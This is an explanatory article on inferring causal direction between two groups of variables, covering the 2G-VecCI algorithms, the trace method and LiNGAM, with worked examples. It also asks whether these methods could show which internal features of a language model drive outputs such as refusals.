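# Inferring causal direction between groups of variables, and whether it can show which internal features drive an AI system's outputs

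## What does it mean for one group of variables to cause another?

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics and machine learning that infers cause and effect from data, usually data collected without experiments. Most of its methods treat each variable as a single number, but scientists often study things that are measured at many points, such as a brain region or the surface temperature of the tropical Pacific. *Vector Causal Inference between Two Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2022) presents a method for inferring which of two groups of variables causes the other.

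Neural networks raise a similar problem. A language model computes a huge number of internal values to turn a prompt into a reply, and researchers who sort those values into groups want to know which groups produce the model's behaviour. Whether a method tested on climate data could help them depends on what "cause" means, and we start with its meaning for single variables.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

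Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use weather stations as an example. Altitude and average temperature vary together, because altitude affects temperature. Add a third variable, the number of days a year with snow on the ground, and suppose that altitude affects snow only by way of temperature. A *causal graph* of this system has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect:

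altitude → temperature → snow

A *structural causal model* adds an equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise term standing for everything else. With invented numbers, and with altitude A (in kilometres), temperature T (in degrees) and snow S (in days) all measured as differences from their averages:

$$A := u_A, \qquad T := -6A + u_T, \qquad S := -8T + u_S$$

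The sign := marks an assignment. The right side produces the left, so nobody may rearrange the second equation to make temperature produce altitude.

An *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a value chosen from outside. Heating a station to five degrees above average, for example, replaces the temperature equation with T := 5 and leaves the other two unchanged. This removes the arrow from altitude to temperature in the graph, so a heated station could be at any altitude, whereas one merely observed to be warm is probably low. Causal claims are claims about interventions. In this model, moving a station up by one kilometre cools it by 6 degrees and so adds 48 days of snow.

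### What shows up in data

Observational data show only patterns of dependence, because they are collected without interventions. The useful pattern is *conditional independence*. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For example, among stations with the same temperature, knowing the altitude doesn't help predict snow.

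Now swap snow for latitude, and suppose that the altitude of a station has nothing to do with how far north it is:

altitude → temperature ← latitude

Temperature is now a *collider*, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, and the pattern of dependence reverses. Altitude and latitude are independent across all stations but dependent among stations with the same temperature, because the more northerly ones must lie lower to be equally warm. Conditioning on a collider, or on anything it causes, makes the collider's causes dependent.

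The general rule is *d-separation*. A set of variables blocks a path in the graph if the path contains a non-collider that is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has nothing downstream of it in the set. The set d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. Three assumptions connect this rule about graphs to data.

The first is the *Markov property*: two variables are conditionally independent given any set that d-separates them. *Faithfulness* is the converse, that the data contain no other independences. It can fail when effects cancel, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) shows how to construct such a case. Suppose higher stations were also drier, so that altitude had its own arrow to snow and the last equation became S := −8T − 48A + u_S. Substituting the temperature equation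 cancels the altitude terms, leaving S = −8u_T + u_S. Altitude and snow are then independent, even though altitude affects snow both directly and through temperature.

The remaining assumption is that there are no *hidden common causes*. If the stations record temperature and air pressure but not altitude, the two records will be dependent because both fall with height. If we assume that every common cause was recorded, we will then wrongly infer a causal link between temperature and pressure.

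### The PC algorithm

Constraint-based discovery runs this reasoning backwards, from independences to a graph. Its classic procedure is the PC algorithm, which takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour:

1. Link every pair of variables.
2. Delete the link between any two variables that a test finds independent, first with no conditioning, then given one neighbouring variable, then given two, and so on. For each deleted link, record the set that separated the pair.
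3. Find each triple a – b – c in which a and c have no link. If b was not in the set that separated a from c, then b must be a collider, so draw a → b ← c.
4. Orient any remaining link for which the other orientation would create a new collider or a cycle.

On altitude, temperature and snow, the algorithm deletes the link between altitude and snow because they are independent given temperature. Temperature was in the separating set, so it is not a collider, and the algorithm leaves the other two links without arrowheads (altitude – temperature – snow). Three graphs fit this result: the chain (altitude → temperature → snow), the reversed chain (altitude ← temperature ← snow) and the fork (altitude ← temperature → snow). *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) works through a similar chain and shows that, with linear equations and normally distributed noise, all three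 graphs can generate exactly the same data, so a larger sample would not help to choose between them. But the graphs imply different effects of interventions. Moving a station up by a kilometre adds 48 days of snow under the first graph and none under the other two.

The algorithm does better with altitude, latitude and temperature. Altitude and latitude are independent without conditioning, so temperature is not in their separating set, and the algorithm draws arrowheads pointing to temperature on both edges.

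With all four variables, the algorithm finds the collider at temperature as before, which leaves only the link between temperature and snow to orient. Altitude and snow are independent given temperature, so temperature is not a collider between them. Since the arrow from altitude already points into temperature, the last arrow must point from temperature to snow. Adding latitude therefore settles the direction of the link between temperature and snow, even though latitude is not one of the variables it connects.

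All of this assumes that the test results are correct, which Averin and colleagues consider the most fragile assumption in practice. A test that misses a real dependence deletes a true link, and that mistake can then cause other links to be oriented wrongly.

### From two variables to two groups

PC cannot determine the causal direction between two single variables, because it relies on conditional independence tests. With no third variable to condition on, it can only test whether X and Y are dependent, and they are dependent whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Some methods determine the direction by making assumptions about the equations that relate the variables. For instance, if the relation is linear and the noise is not normally distributed, regressing the effect on the cause leaves residuals that are independent of the cause, and Ni shows that the reverse regression does not.

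Two groups are different because the variables within each group can also be tested against each other. Let X be {altitude, latitude} and Y be {temperature, snow}. Altitude and latitude are independent without conditioning, but dependent given all of Y. If every arrow between the groups ran from Y to X, conditioning on all of Y could remove a dependence within X but could not create one. So the arrows run from X to Y. The method of Wahl and colleagues is based on changes of this kind.

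*Foundations of Causal Discovery on Groups of Variables* (Wahl, Ninad and Runge, 2023) defines group X as a true cause of group Y if a directed path leads from at least one member of X to at least one member of Y.

Under this definition, a chain of arrows through three or more groups need not be causal from end to end. Suppose X affects one member of a middle group, a different member of that group affects Z, and neither member affects the other. A graph drawn over groups then shows X → middle → Z, even though intervening on X would not change Z. Wahl and colleagues call X an *apparent* cause of Z.

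The second consequence can arise with only two groups. One variable in X may affect a variable in Y while a different variable in Y affects a different variable in X. Each group then causes the other, even though no single variable is part of a cycle. The two-group method rules this out by assuming that all arrows between the groups run in the same direction. Below, *causal direction* means the direction of those arrows.

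### Activations and features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*. An *activation* is any number that the network computes while it processes an input. In a transformer, the design behind today's AI assistants, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position. Neither part overwrites what came before. Each adds its result to a running sum, the *residual stream*, and later layers take that sum as their input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

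$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ is the first encoding of the text and the other terms are what the two parts of each layer have added.

The network's *computation graph* records which activations it calculates from which others. The graph has no cycles, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) treats it as a complete causal graph from input to output. But it is far too large to read, and single activations are poor units for a causal explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The paper's example is a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

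Researchers therefore look for *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, in the simplest case a weighted sum of many of them, and ideally it matches one recognisable concept. A common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite a list of activations x as a few active features out of a large dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

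The first equation computes how active feature i is (ReLU turns negative values into zero). The second rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activity. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the total activity, and the penalty keeps most features at zero for any input.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a token. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. That is enough to find striking features, but a method that uses only the features cannot condition on the remaining variance, which may be up to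 35%. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

The training objective doesn't refer to the model's output either. Mueller and colleagues therefore class sparse autoencoders as correlational, meaning that they supply candidate variables but don't show what those variables do.

### Direction and mediation

Suppose the features in group X become active when a request looks dangerous, those in group Y become active when the system is about to apologize, and the output we want to explain is a refusal. The question "Which group drives the output?" can then mean two things.

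It can be a question about *direction*: do the arrows between the groups run from X to Y or from Y to X? In other words, which group is upstream? Or it can be a question about *mediation*: when a change in the input changes the output, how much of that effect passes through each group? Mueller and colleagues measure the second quantity as an *indirect effect*:

$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid do(z = z_2))$$

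Here m is a measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal, and z is the chosen group. The group naturally takes the value z₁ on input x, and z₂ is a replacement value. Taking the replacement from a run on another input is called activation patching.

The two questions can have different answers even in tiny networks. In the table below, effects add up, and a change in the input raises the output by one unit in total.

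| Wiring | Upstream group | Effect through X | Effect through Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| input → X → Y → output | X | 1 | 1 |
| input → X → output, with X → Y as a side branch | X | 1 | 0 |
| input → X → output and input → Y → output, equally strong | neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

X is upstream of Y in the first two rows, so a perfect test of direction would give the same result for both. But Y carries the whole effect in the first row and none of it in the second. X also carries the whole effect in the first row, so it is a mistake to ask which *one* drives the output there. In the third row, there is no causal direction between the groups, although each carries half of the effect.

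Mediation also requires a different kind of evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example. If a layer's activations predict refusals, one can read refusal off that layer, but the layer may not produce the refusals, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both. If replacing the activations changes the refusal rate, that supports a causal claim, at least for the prompts tested. The two-group method infers a direction from observational data alone, so even a correct verdict that X is upstream of Y would be compatible with either of the first two rows.

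## How can conditional independence show which of two groups is the cause?

In the weather station example, group X contains altitude and latitude, and group Y contains temperature and snow. Altitude and latitude are independent until we condition on Y, but temperature and snow are dependent whether or not we condition on X. The method of Wahl and colleagues looks for this kind of asymmetry. It tests for dependence only between variables in the same group, with and without conditioning on the other group, and compares how much the dependence changes within each group.

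### Two principles

The proofs start from a causal graph over all the single variables in both groups. The graph has no cycles, the data satisfy the Markov property and faithfulness, there are no hidden common causes, and every arrow between the groups runs the same way. Wahl and colleagues also assume that the two groups are dependent, since otherwise there would be no direction to find. Call the cause X and the effect Y. Two principles then hold:

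- P1: conditioning on the cause creates no new dependence inside the effect.
- P2: conditioning on the effect removes no dependence inside the cause.

In symbols, with ⊥ for "independent of", P1 means that there is no pair of variables in Y and no set S of other variables in Y (possibly empty) for which

$$Y_k \perp Y_\ell \mid S \quad\text{and}\quad Y_k \not\perp Y_\ell \mid S, X$$

and P2 means that there is no pair in X and no set S of other variables in X for which

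$$X_i \not\perp X_j \mid S \quad\text{and}\quad X_i \perp X_j \mid S, Y$$

Conditioning on the cause can remove dependence among the variables in the effect group, and conditioning on the effect can create dependence among the variables in the cause group, as it does with altitude and latitude.

To prove P1, suppose that two variables in Y are independent given S. By faithfulness, S blocks every path between them. We then need to check whether adding X to the conditioning set could open one of these paths.

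- If the path stays inside Y, adding X could open it only at a collider with a member of X downstream. There is no such collider, because no arrow leads from Y to X.
- If the path visits X, it has to leave Y and come back, so it looks like Yₖ … ← X′ … X″ → … Yₗ, where X′ and X″ may be the same variable. An arrow on the path points out of X′, so X′ is not a collider, and conditioning on it blocks the path.

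Every path therefore stays blocked, and by the Markov property the two variables are still independent given S and X.

To prove P2, suppose that two variables in X are dependent given S. By the Markov property, S leaves at least one path between them open. That path can't go through Y, because it would enter and leave Y along arrows that both point into Y (→ Y′ … Y″ ←), and there is always a collider between two arrowheads that face each other. The collider and its descendants are all in Y, while S contains only members of X, so the path would be blocked. The open path therefore lies entirely inside X. Adding Y to the conditioning set can't close it, because conditioning closes a path only at a non-collider on that path. By faithfulness, the two variables are still dependent given S and Y.

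Both proofs require all arrows between the groups to point the same way. If some arrows ran from X to Y but others formed a collider Y₁ → X₁ ← Y₂, conditioning on X could create a dependence between variables in Y and violate P1.

### When is there something to see?

P1 and P2 only rule changes out. To infer a direction, we also need one of the allowed changes to happen, and Wahl and colleagues state two conditions under which it does. Condition C1 is that some pair in X is independent given a set S of other variables in X, but dependent once we add Y:

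$$X_i \perp X_j \mid S \quad\text{and}\quad X_i \not\perp X_j \mid S, Y$$

Condition C2 is that some pair in Y is dependent given a set S of other variables in Y, but independent once we add X:

$$Y_k \not\perp Y_\ell \mid S \quad\text{and}\quad Y_k \perp Y_\ell \mid S, X$$

C1 usually arises from a collider in the effect group, Xᵢ → Yₖ ← Xⱼ, where Xᵢ and Xⱼ have no direct link. Both arrows from X must point to the same member of Y. In X₁ → Y₁ → Y₂ ← X₂, they point to different members, and the path stays blocked when we condition on all of Y because Y₁ is a non-collider.

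C1 can hold without a collider in Y, although Wahl and colleagues describe one as necessary. Suppose that X₁ → X₃ ← X₂ inside the cause group, and that X₃ also has an arrow to Y₁. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, but conditioning on Y₁ makes them dependent because Y₁ is downstream of the collider X₃. This satisfies C1 even though no member of Y has two direct causes in X. The error doesn't affect the theorems, because their proofs don't use the graphical description.

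C2 usually holds because Yₖ and Yₗ have a common cause in X, Yₖ ← Xᵢ → Yₗ. In general, S must separate the pair in the graph over Y alone, while an open path through X connects them in the full graph. If there is an arrow between Yₖ and Yₗ, no conditioning set can make them independent, so pairs like temperature and snow don't satisfy C2. A path such as Yₖ ← X₁ → X₃ ← X₂ → Yₗ isn't enough, because the collider X₃ blocks it unless S contains something downstream of X₃.

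Theorem 1 then follows. It states that, under the assumptions above, the observational distribution determines the causal direction if C1 or C2 holds. If conditioning on Y creates a dependence inside X, then X must be the cause, because P1 rules out such a change when Y is the cause. If conditioning on X removes a dependence inside Y, then X must again be the cause, because P2 rules out that change when Y is the cause. A single change of either kind is enough. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the equations, so it covers both linear and nonlinear effects.

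### Counting links

With real data, one changed pair is weak evidence, since the change may come from an error in one of the tests. Wahl and colleagues therefore count changes over the whole group.

They use the first two steps of the PC algorithm, known as its *skeleton phase*, which delete links but don't orient them. The *edge density* of a group is the share of possible links that survive. In a group of n variables it is the number of surviving links divided by n(n − 1)/2. Write G_X for the links that survive when the algorithm runs on X alone, and G_{X|Y} for those that survive when every test also conditions on all of Y. The change in density is

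$$d(X \mid Y) = \text{density}(G_{X \mid Y}) - \text{density}(G_X)$$

and d(Y | X) is the same with the groups swapped. The *direction score* is the difference between the two changes:

$$\text{score} = d(X \mid Y) - d(Y \mid X)$$

Theorem 2 connects the score to the conditions. If X is the cause and every test result is correct, X loses no links (by P2), so d(X | Y) is at least zero, and Y gains none (by P1), so d(Y | X) is at most zero. C1 makes d(X | Y) strictly positive, and C2 makes d(Y | X) strictly negative. Either condition is enough to make the score positive. If Y is the cause, the signs are reversed. The score compares each group with itself, so it doesn't matter if one group starts out denser than the other.

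At the weather stations, altitude and latitude gain a link, while temperature and snow keep theirs, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

The new link may join a different pair from the one that satisfies C1. In X₁ → Y₁ ← X₃ → X₂, conditioning on Y makes X₁ and X₂ dependent, but conditioning on X₃ as well makes them independent again, so the skeleton phase still deletes their link. The new link joins X₁ and X₃.

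### The algorithm and its threshold

The procedure based on Theorem 2 is called 2G-VecCI.PC, short for "two-group vector causal inference" with the PC algorithm:

1. Run the skeleton phase on X and compute the edge density.
2. Run it again with all of Y added to the conditioning set of every test, and compute d(X | Y).
3. Swap the groups and repeat, to get d(Y | X).
4. Subtract to get the direction score.
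5. If the score is above a threshold α, return "X is the cause of Y". If it is below −α, return "Y is the cause of X". Otherwise, return "Causal direction cannot be determined".

A one-sided version computes only one of the two changes and uses its sign to decide which group is the cause. It takes less computation, but Wahl and colleagues found it more sensitive to test errors.

The threshold α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far the final score must be from zero for the algorithm to give an answer. With a high value, the algorithm answers only in clear cases. Wahl and colleagues set α to 0.01 in most of their simulations. They also used 0.01 for the significance level of the independence tests, a separate setting that determines whether a link is kept.

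The score is a difference between proportions, not a probability, so the meaning of a given α depends on group size. A group of 10 variables has 45 possible links, and adding or removing one changes the density by 0.022. With α at 0.01, a single mistaken link in any group of up to 14 variables can therefore lead the method to infer a direction. A group of 100 has 4,950 possible links, so if all the changes are in that group, 50 links must change to pass the same threshold.

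Wahl and colleagues prove that 2G-VecCI.PC returns the correct direction in the limit of infinite data if the assumptions hold, C1 or C2 holds, and the independence test becomes exact as the sample grows. The guarantee holds only if α is smaller than the true score. If the only real change is one link in a group of 100 variables, the score is about 0.0002, which is below an α of 0.01 however much data there is.

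Conditioning on a whole group is also difficult in practice. When the relations are linear, one can regress each variable in X on all of Y and run the skeleton phase on the residuals, which are the parts of X that Y doesn't predict. The published method needs more samples than the total number of variables in the two groups, and it assumes the samples are independent draws from one distribution. Even then, Theorem 2 holds only if the tests are free of errors.

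### A worked example

Let each group have two variables. X₁ and X₂ are independent with variance 1, and

$$Y_1 := X_1 + X_2 + e_1, \qquad Y_2 := X_1 + e_2$$

where the noise terms e₁ and e₂ are independent of each other and of X, also with variance 1. All variables are normally distributed, so a partial correlation of zero is the same as conditional independence. Both conditions hold. Y₁ is a collider between X₁ and X₂, which gives C1, and X₁ is a common cause of Y₁ and Y₂, which gives C2.

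The variance of Y₁ is 3, the variance of Y₂ is 2, and their covariance is 1 because they share only X₁. Their correlation is therefore 1/√6, or about 0.41. Once we know X₁ and X₂, only independent noise terms remain in Y₁ and Y₂, so their partial correlation given X is 0.

In X the change goes the other way. The correlation between X₁ and X₂ is 0 by construction. To condition on Y, put the coefficients of the two equations into a matrix A. The inverse of the covariance matrix of X given Y is then

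$$I + A^{\top}A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The partial correlation is minus the off-diagonal entry divided by the square root of the product of the diagonal entries, which is −1/√6, or about −0.41. It is negative because either X₁ or X₂ could account for a high Y₁, so when Y₁ is high, learning that X₁ is also high makes a high X₂ less likely.

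| Pair | Conditioning on | Correlation | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂ | nothing | 0 | no |
| X₁, X₂ | Y | −0.41 | yes |
| Y₁, Y₂ | nothing | 0.41 | yes |
| Y₁, Y₂ | X | 0 | no |

Each group has only one possible link, so every density is 0 or 1. X's density goes from 0 to 1 and Y's goes from 1 to 0. The score is 1 − (−1) = 2, the highest possible value, and the algorithm returns "X is the cause of Y".

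With a finite sample, some of the four tests may give the wrong result. Each mistake lowers the score by 1, so the verdict stays the same after one mistake, becomes "cannot be determined" after two, and reverses only after three. A correlation of 0.41 is also easy to detect, since an estimate of that size reaches the 1% significance level with about 40 samples.

### When neither condition holds

If neither C1 nor C2 holds, conditioning doesn't change any links in either group. With perfect tests, the score is exactly zero, and the algorithm returns "Causal direction cannot be determined". This can happen for two different reasons.

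Sometimes conditional independences can't show which group is the cause. In the chain X₁ → X₂ → Y₁ → Y₂, the two variables in each group stay dependent whichever other variables we condition on. Reversing every arrow gives a graph in which Y causes X, with exactly the same conditional independences, so no algorithm can determine the direction from them alone.

In other cases the answer is in the data and the method doesn't look for it. Consider

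X₂ → X₁ → Y₂ ← Y₁

Again the link inside each group remains, and the score is zero. But X₁ and Y₁ are independent, and they become dependent given Y₂. The PC algorithm, run on all four variables together, would identify Y₂ as a collider and draw the arrow from X₁ to Y₂, which gives the direction. 2G-VecCI.PC misses this because it leaves out tests between groups, such as the test of X₁ against Y₁, to save a lot of work when the groups are large.

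The score can also be zero when the groups are very dense. If an arrow joins every pair of variables within X and every pair within Y, X cannot gain any links and Y cannot lose any.

With real data, test errors push the score above or below zero, so it will rarely be exactly zero even when the true value is zero. In small groups, one error is enough to push it past a threshold of 0.01. The algorithm may well output a direction when neither condition holds, and nothing in the output would distinguish that case from a sound inference.

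### Conditioning on everything at once

The second algorithm, 2G-VecCI.Full, skips the search for separating sets. It tests each pair of variables in a group for conditional independence twice, first given all the other variables in that group, and then given the other group as well. It uses edge densities, the score and the threshold in the same way as the first algorithm.

2G-VecCI.Full runs two tests per pair, so the number of tests is fixed in advance. For two groups of 30 variables each, it runs 1,740 tests. The number of tests in 2G-VecCI.PC depends on the data and can grow exponentially in the worst case. However, every test in 2G-VecCI.Full has a large conditioning set.

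The links also have a different meaning. Two variables with a common effect in their own group get a link even if neither affects the other, because conditioning on the rest of the group includes conditioning on that common effect, which is a collider. The resulting graph is called the *moralized graph*. If one member of a group is an effect of all the others, every pair in the group has a link from the start, and conditioning on the other group can't add any.

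The earlier example of a collider inside X shows how 2G-VecCI.PC and 2G-VecCI.Full differ. Suppose X₁ → X₃ ← X₂ and X₃ → Y₁ → Y₂. In 2G-VecCI.PC, X starts with two of its three possible links and gains the third when we condition on Y, so the score is 1/3. In 2G-VecCI.Full, the test between X₁ and X₂ already conditions on X₃, so X starts with all three links, conditioning on Y adds none, and the score is zero.

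2G-VecCI.Full has a partial theoretical guarantee, although Wahl and colleagues list it as having none. P1 and P2 hold for every choice of S, including all the other variables in the group, so 2G-VecCI.Full can't return the reversed direction if the causal graph satisfies the assumptions and the tests make no mistakes. However, it isn't guaranteed to return a direction when C1 or C2 holds. In simulations it was still the more accurate of the two algorithms overall.

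### Groups without causal arrows inside them

So far, every link inside a group has come from a causal graph over single variables, but such a graph makes little sense for many groups. If X is a map of sea surface temperatures, it seems wrong to say that the temperature in one grid box directly causes the temperature in the next. Ninad, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation*, point out that a causal graph of grid boxes would depend strongly on the grid's resolution. They add that variables inside a group may affect each other faster than the instruments can record, which shows up as cycles in the graph, or may share unmeasured causes.

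Wahl and colleagues therefore propose a second model, which they call *semi-causal*:

$$X := \eta_X, \qquad Y := f(X, \eta_Y), \qquad \eta_X \perp \eta_Y$$

Here η_X and η_Y are lists of noise terms, with one term for each variable. The two lists are independent of each other, but the terms within a list may depend on one another in any way. Only the step from X to Y has a causal meaning. The model allows, for instance, a hidden common cause of several variables in X, as long as it doesn't also affect Y directly. Links inside a group have no direction, and two variables in X are linked if they are dependent given all the others in X. 2G-VecCI.Full counts these links.

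P1 and P2 no longer follow from the assumptions. Their proofs used faithfulness to a causal graph over single variables, and Wahl and colleagues have no equally general assumption to put in its place. They offer a small example to argue that violations should be rare:

$$Y_1 := bX_1 + \eta_1, \qquad Y_2 := cX_2 + \eta_2$$

All the variables are normally distributed, X₁, X₂, η₁ and η₂ each have variance 1, the covariance of X₁ and X₂ is a, and the covariance of η₁ and η₂ is d. The covariance of Y₁ and Y₂ is then abc + d, and conditioning on X leaves d. For conditioning on X to create a dependence, Y₁ and Y₂ have to start out independent, which requires

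$$abc = -d$$

with d not equal to zero. The numbers b and c describe how X affects Y, while a and d describe the noise. If nature sets the effects independently of the noise, an exact match between them would be a coincidence. Violating P2 requires another coincidence, for which Wahl and colleagues give no formula. In this example it works out as

$$\frac{a}{1-a^2} = \frac{-bcd}{1-d^2}$$

with a not equal to zero.

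Such a coincidence can make the algorithm return the wrong direction with the most extreme score it can give. For example, a = 0.5, b = c = 1 and d = −0.5 satisfy both equations. Y₁ and Y₂ are then independent and have a correlation of −0.5 given X, while X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.5 and are independent given Y. The score is −2, so the algorithm returns "Y is the cause of X", although X is the cause.

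An exact match is unlikely, but in a finite sample an approximate match can produce the same error. If d is −0.4, neither equation holds. The correlation between Y₁ and Y₂ is then 0.05, and the partial correlation between X₁ and X₂ given Y is 0.08. With 200 samples, a test at the 1% level would usually miss both while detecting the other two correlations (0.5 and −0.4), and the algorithm would again return the wrong direction with a score of −2. An estimated correlation of 0.05 is significant at the 1% level only with about 2,650 samples or more.

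## How well does the method find the direction, and what are its rivals?

The proofs for 2G-VecCI assume infinite data and tests that are never wrong, so its accuracy on samples of ordinary size has to be measured in experiments. Most of these experiments compare it with other methods, which use different signs to infer the causal direction. Some rivals assume more about the equations between the groups, for instance that every effect is linear. Another runs the PC algorithm on all the individual variables.

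### The trace method

Janzing, Hoyer and Schölkopf (2009), in *Telling cause from effect based on high-dimensional observations*, proposed the trace method for linear effects:

$$Y := AX + E$$

The matrix A holds the effect of each member of X on each member of Y, and the noise E is independent of X. The method assumes that A is unrelated to Σ_X, the covariance matrix of X, so that A has no tendency to stretch X most in the directions where X varies most or least.

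The check uses the *normalized trace* τ, the average of the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a covariance matrix, this is the average variance. If A and Σ_X are unrelated and the groups are large, then

$$\tau(A\Sigma_X A^{\top}) \approx \tau(\Sigma_X)\,\tau(AA^{\top})$$

The left side is the average variance that X passes on to Y. The right side is the average variance of X, multiplied by what X would pass on if its members were independent with variance 1. Janzing and colleagues measure the mismatch as

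$$\Delta_{X \to Y} = \log \frac{\tau(A\Sigma_X A^{\top})}{\tau(\Sigma_X)\,\tau(AA^{\top})}$$

and show that if Σ_X has a random orientation, the chance of a large mismatch shrinks exponentially with the number of variables in X.

A small example shows why the reverse direction fails the check. Let each group have four independent variables, with Yⱼ := aⱼXⱼ and no noise.

| | Variance of Xⱼ | aⱼ² | Variance of Yⱼ | 1/aⱼ² |
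|---|---|---|---|---|
| j = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| j = 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| j = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| j = 4 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 0.25 |
| Average | 2 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.625 |

The product of the averages from X to Y is 2 × 2.5 = 5, which equals the average variance of Y, so Δ is 0. The map from Y to X multiplies each variance by 1/aⱼ², and the product of the averages is 5 × 0.625 = 3.125. The average variance of X is 2, so Δ is log(2/3.125), or about −0.45. It is negative because the reverse map shrinks the members of Y that vary most.

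This happens in general when there is no noise. For groups of equal size and an invertible A, Janzing and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{X \to Y} + \Delta_{Y \to X} = -\log\left(\mathbb{E}[Z]\;\mathbb{E}[1/Z]\right)$$

where Z is an eigenvalue of AAᵀ picked at random. The right side is negative unless all the eigenvalues are equal, so if Δ is zero in the causal direction, it must be negative in the other. If A stretches every direction equally, as a rotation does, there is nothing to see. And if A happened to damp the most variable directions of X, the assumption would be false and the method could name the wrong group.

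Noise doesn't affect the condition in the causal direction, as *Group invariance principles for causal generative models* (2017) points out, but it changes the regression of X on Y. Janzing and colleagues prove that the reverse Δ is positive if A is a rotation and the noise has the same variance in every direction. They therefore choose whichever direction has Δ closer to zero, regardless of sign.

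The reverse Δ can also be exactly zero, between the negative and positive cases, and then the method can't tell the directions apart even with infinite data. In the example above, adding independent noise to each member of Y raises the reverse Δ from −0.45 to −0.12 at variance 1, to zero at a variance just under 2, and to +0.12 at variance 5.

The original method also has to invert the covariance matrix of each group, so it needs more samples than variables. *Testing whether linear equations are causal* (Zscheischler, Janzing and Zhang, 2012) removed this limit for the noiseless case. It used free probability theory, which extends independence from random numbers to large random matrices. If a large matrix is randomly oriented relative to another, the theory shows that the normalized trace of their product is close to the product of their normalized traces.

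Suppose there are k samples of n variables, with k no larger than n. The samples then span only r = k − 1 dimensions, so the estimates Â and Σ̂ can be far from the true matrices. But the missing dimensions distort the traces in a predictable way, and a factor n/r corrects for it:

$$\hat\Delta_{X \to Y} = \log \frac{\tau(\hat A \hat\Sigma_X \hat A^{\top})}{\frac{n}{r}\,\tau(\hat A^{\top}\hat A)\,\tau(\hat\Sigma_X)}$$

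If the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of variables, this tends to zero in the causal direction and to a negative number in the reverse direction (again unless A stretches every direction equally). The result doesn't extend to noisy data, for which Zscheischler and colleagues need further assumptions, such as that most entries of A are zero and the noise is uncorrelated across variables.

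The method also includes a significance test, which checks whether the real trace is unusual compared with the traces obtained by randomly rotating the estimated covariance matrix many times. The method infers a causal direction only when the test rejects one direction and not the other. If the test rejects both, there may be a hidden common cause, which in the noiseless theory typically makes Δ̂ negative in both directions. *Testing Causality for High Dimensional Data* (2023) later derived high-probability bounds for Δ and for a family of similar measures.

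### Non-normal noise

The trace method uses only variances and covariances. LiNGAM, the "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model", uses the rest of the distribution. It relies on the residual test for two single variables, where the residuals are independent of the predictor only when the effect is regressed on the cause.

Entner and Hoyer (2012), in *Estimating a Causal Order among Groups of Variables in Linear Models*, apply this to whole groups. They regress every member of Y on all of X, test whether the residuals are jointly independent of X, then swap the groups and repeat. The noise terms may depend on each other within a group, but not across groups. Testing two long vectors for independence takes many samples, so they also offer a "pairwise measure", which compares the likelihoods of the two directions for one pair of variables at a time, after subtracting the effects of the other variables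 in the candidate cause group.

*Functional Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (2024) contains a theorem that the order of two linearly related vectors of equal size is identifiable if and only if at least one of them is not normal. The underlying result requires invertible matrices, and the theorem can fail without them. Suppose X has one normal and one non-normal member, only the normal one affects Y, and all the noise in Y is normal. Then a linear model fits equally well in both directions, even though X as a whole is not normal.

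All of these methods take the groups as given. *GroupLiNGAM* (Kawahara, Bollen and colleagues, 2010) addresses the harder problem of finding both the groups and their order, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Nonlinear effects with added noise

Göbler, Windisch and Drton (2025), in *Nonlinear Causal Discovery for Grouped Data*, allow the effects to be nonlinear but require the noise to be added at the end:

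$$Y := f(X) + N, \qquad N \perp X$$

For example, suppose X and Y are single variables and Y := exp(X) + N. Regressing Y on X leaves N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with Y but still depend on it, because high values of Y determine X more precisely than low values do. This difference reveals that X causes Y.

Göbler and colleagues prove that the direction between two vectors is identifiable unless f, the distribution of X and the distribution of the noise together satisfy a particular differential equation. For single variables, the exceptions are rare: once f and the noise are fixed, the distributions of the cause that satisfy the equation form only a three-dimensional family within an infinite-dimensional space. The exceptions include linear effects with normal noise. It is not yet known how the exceptions for vectors depend on the group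 sizes.

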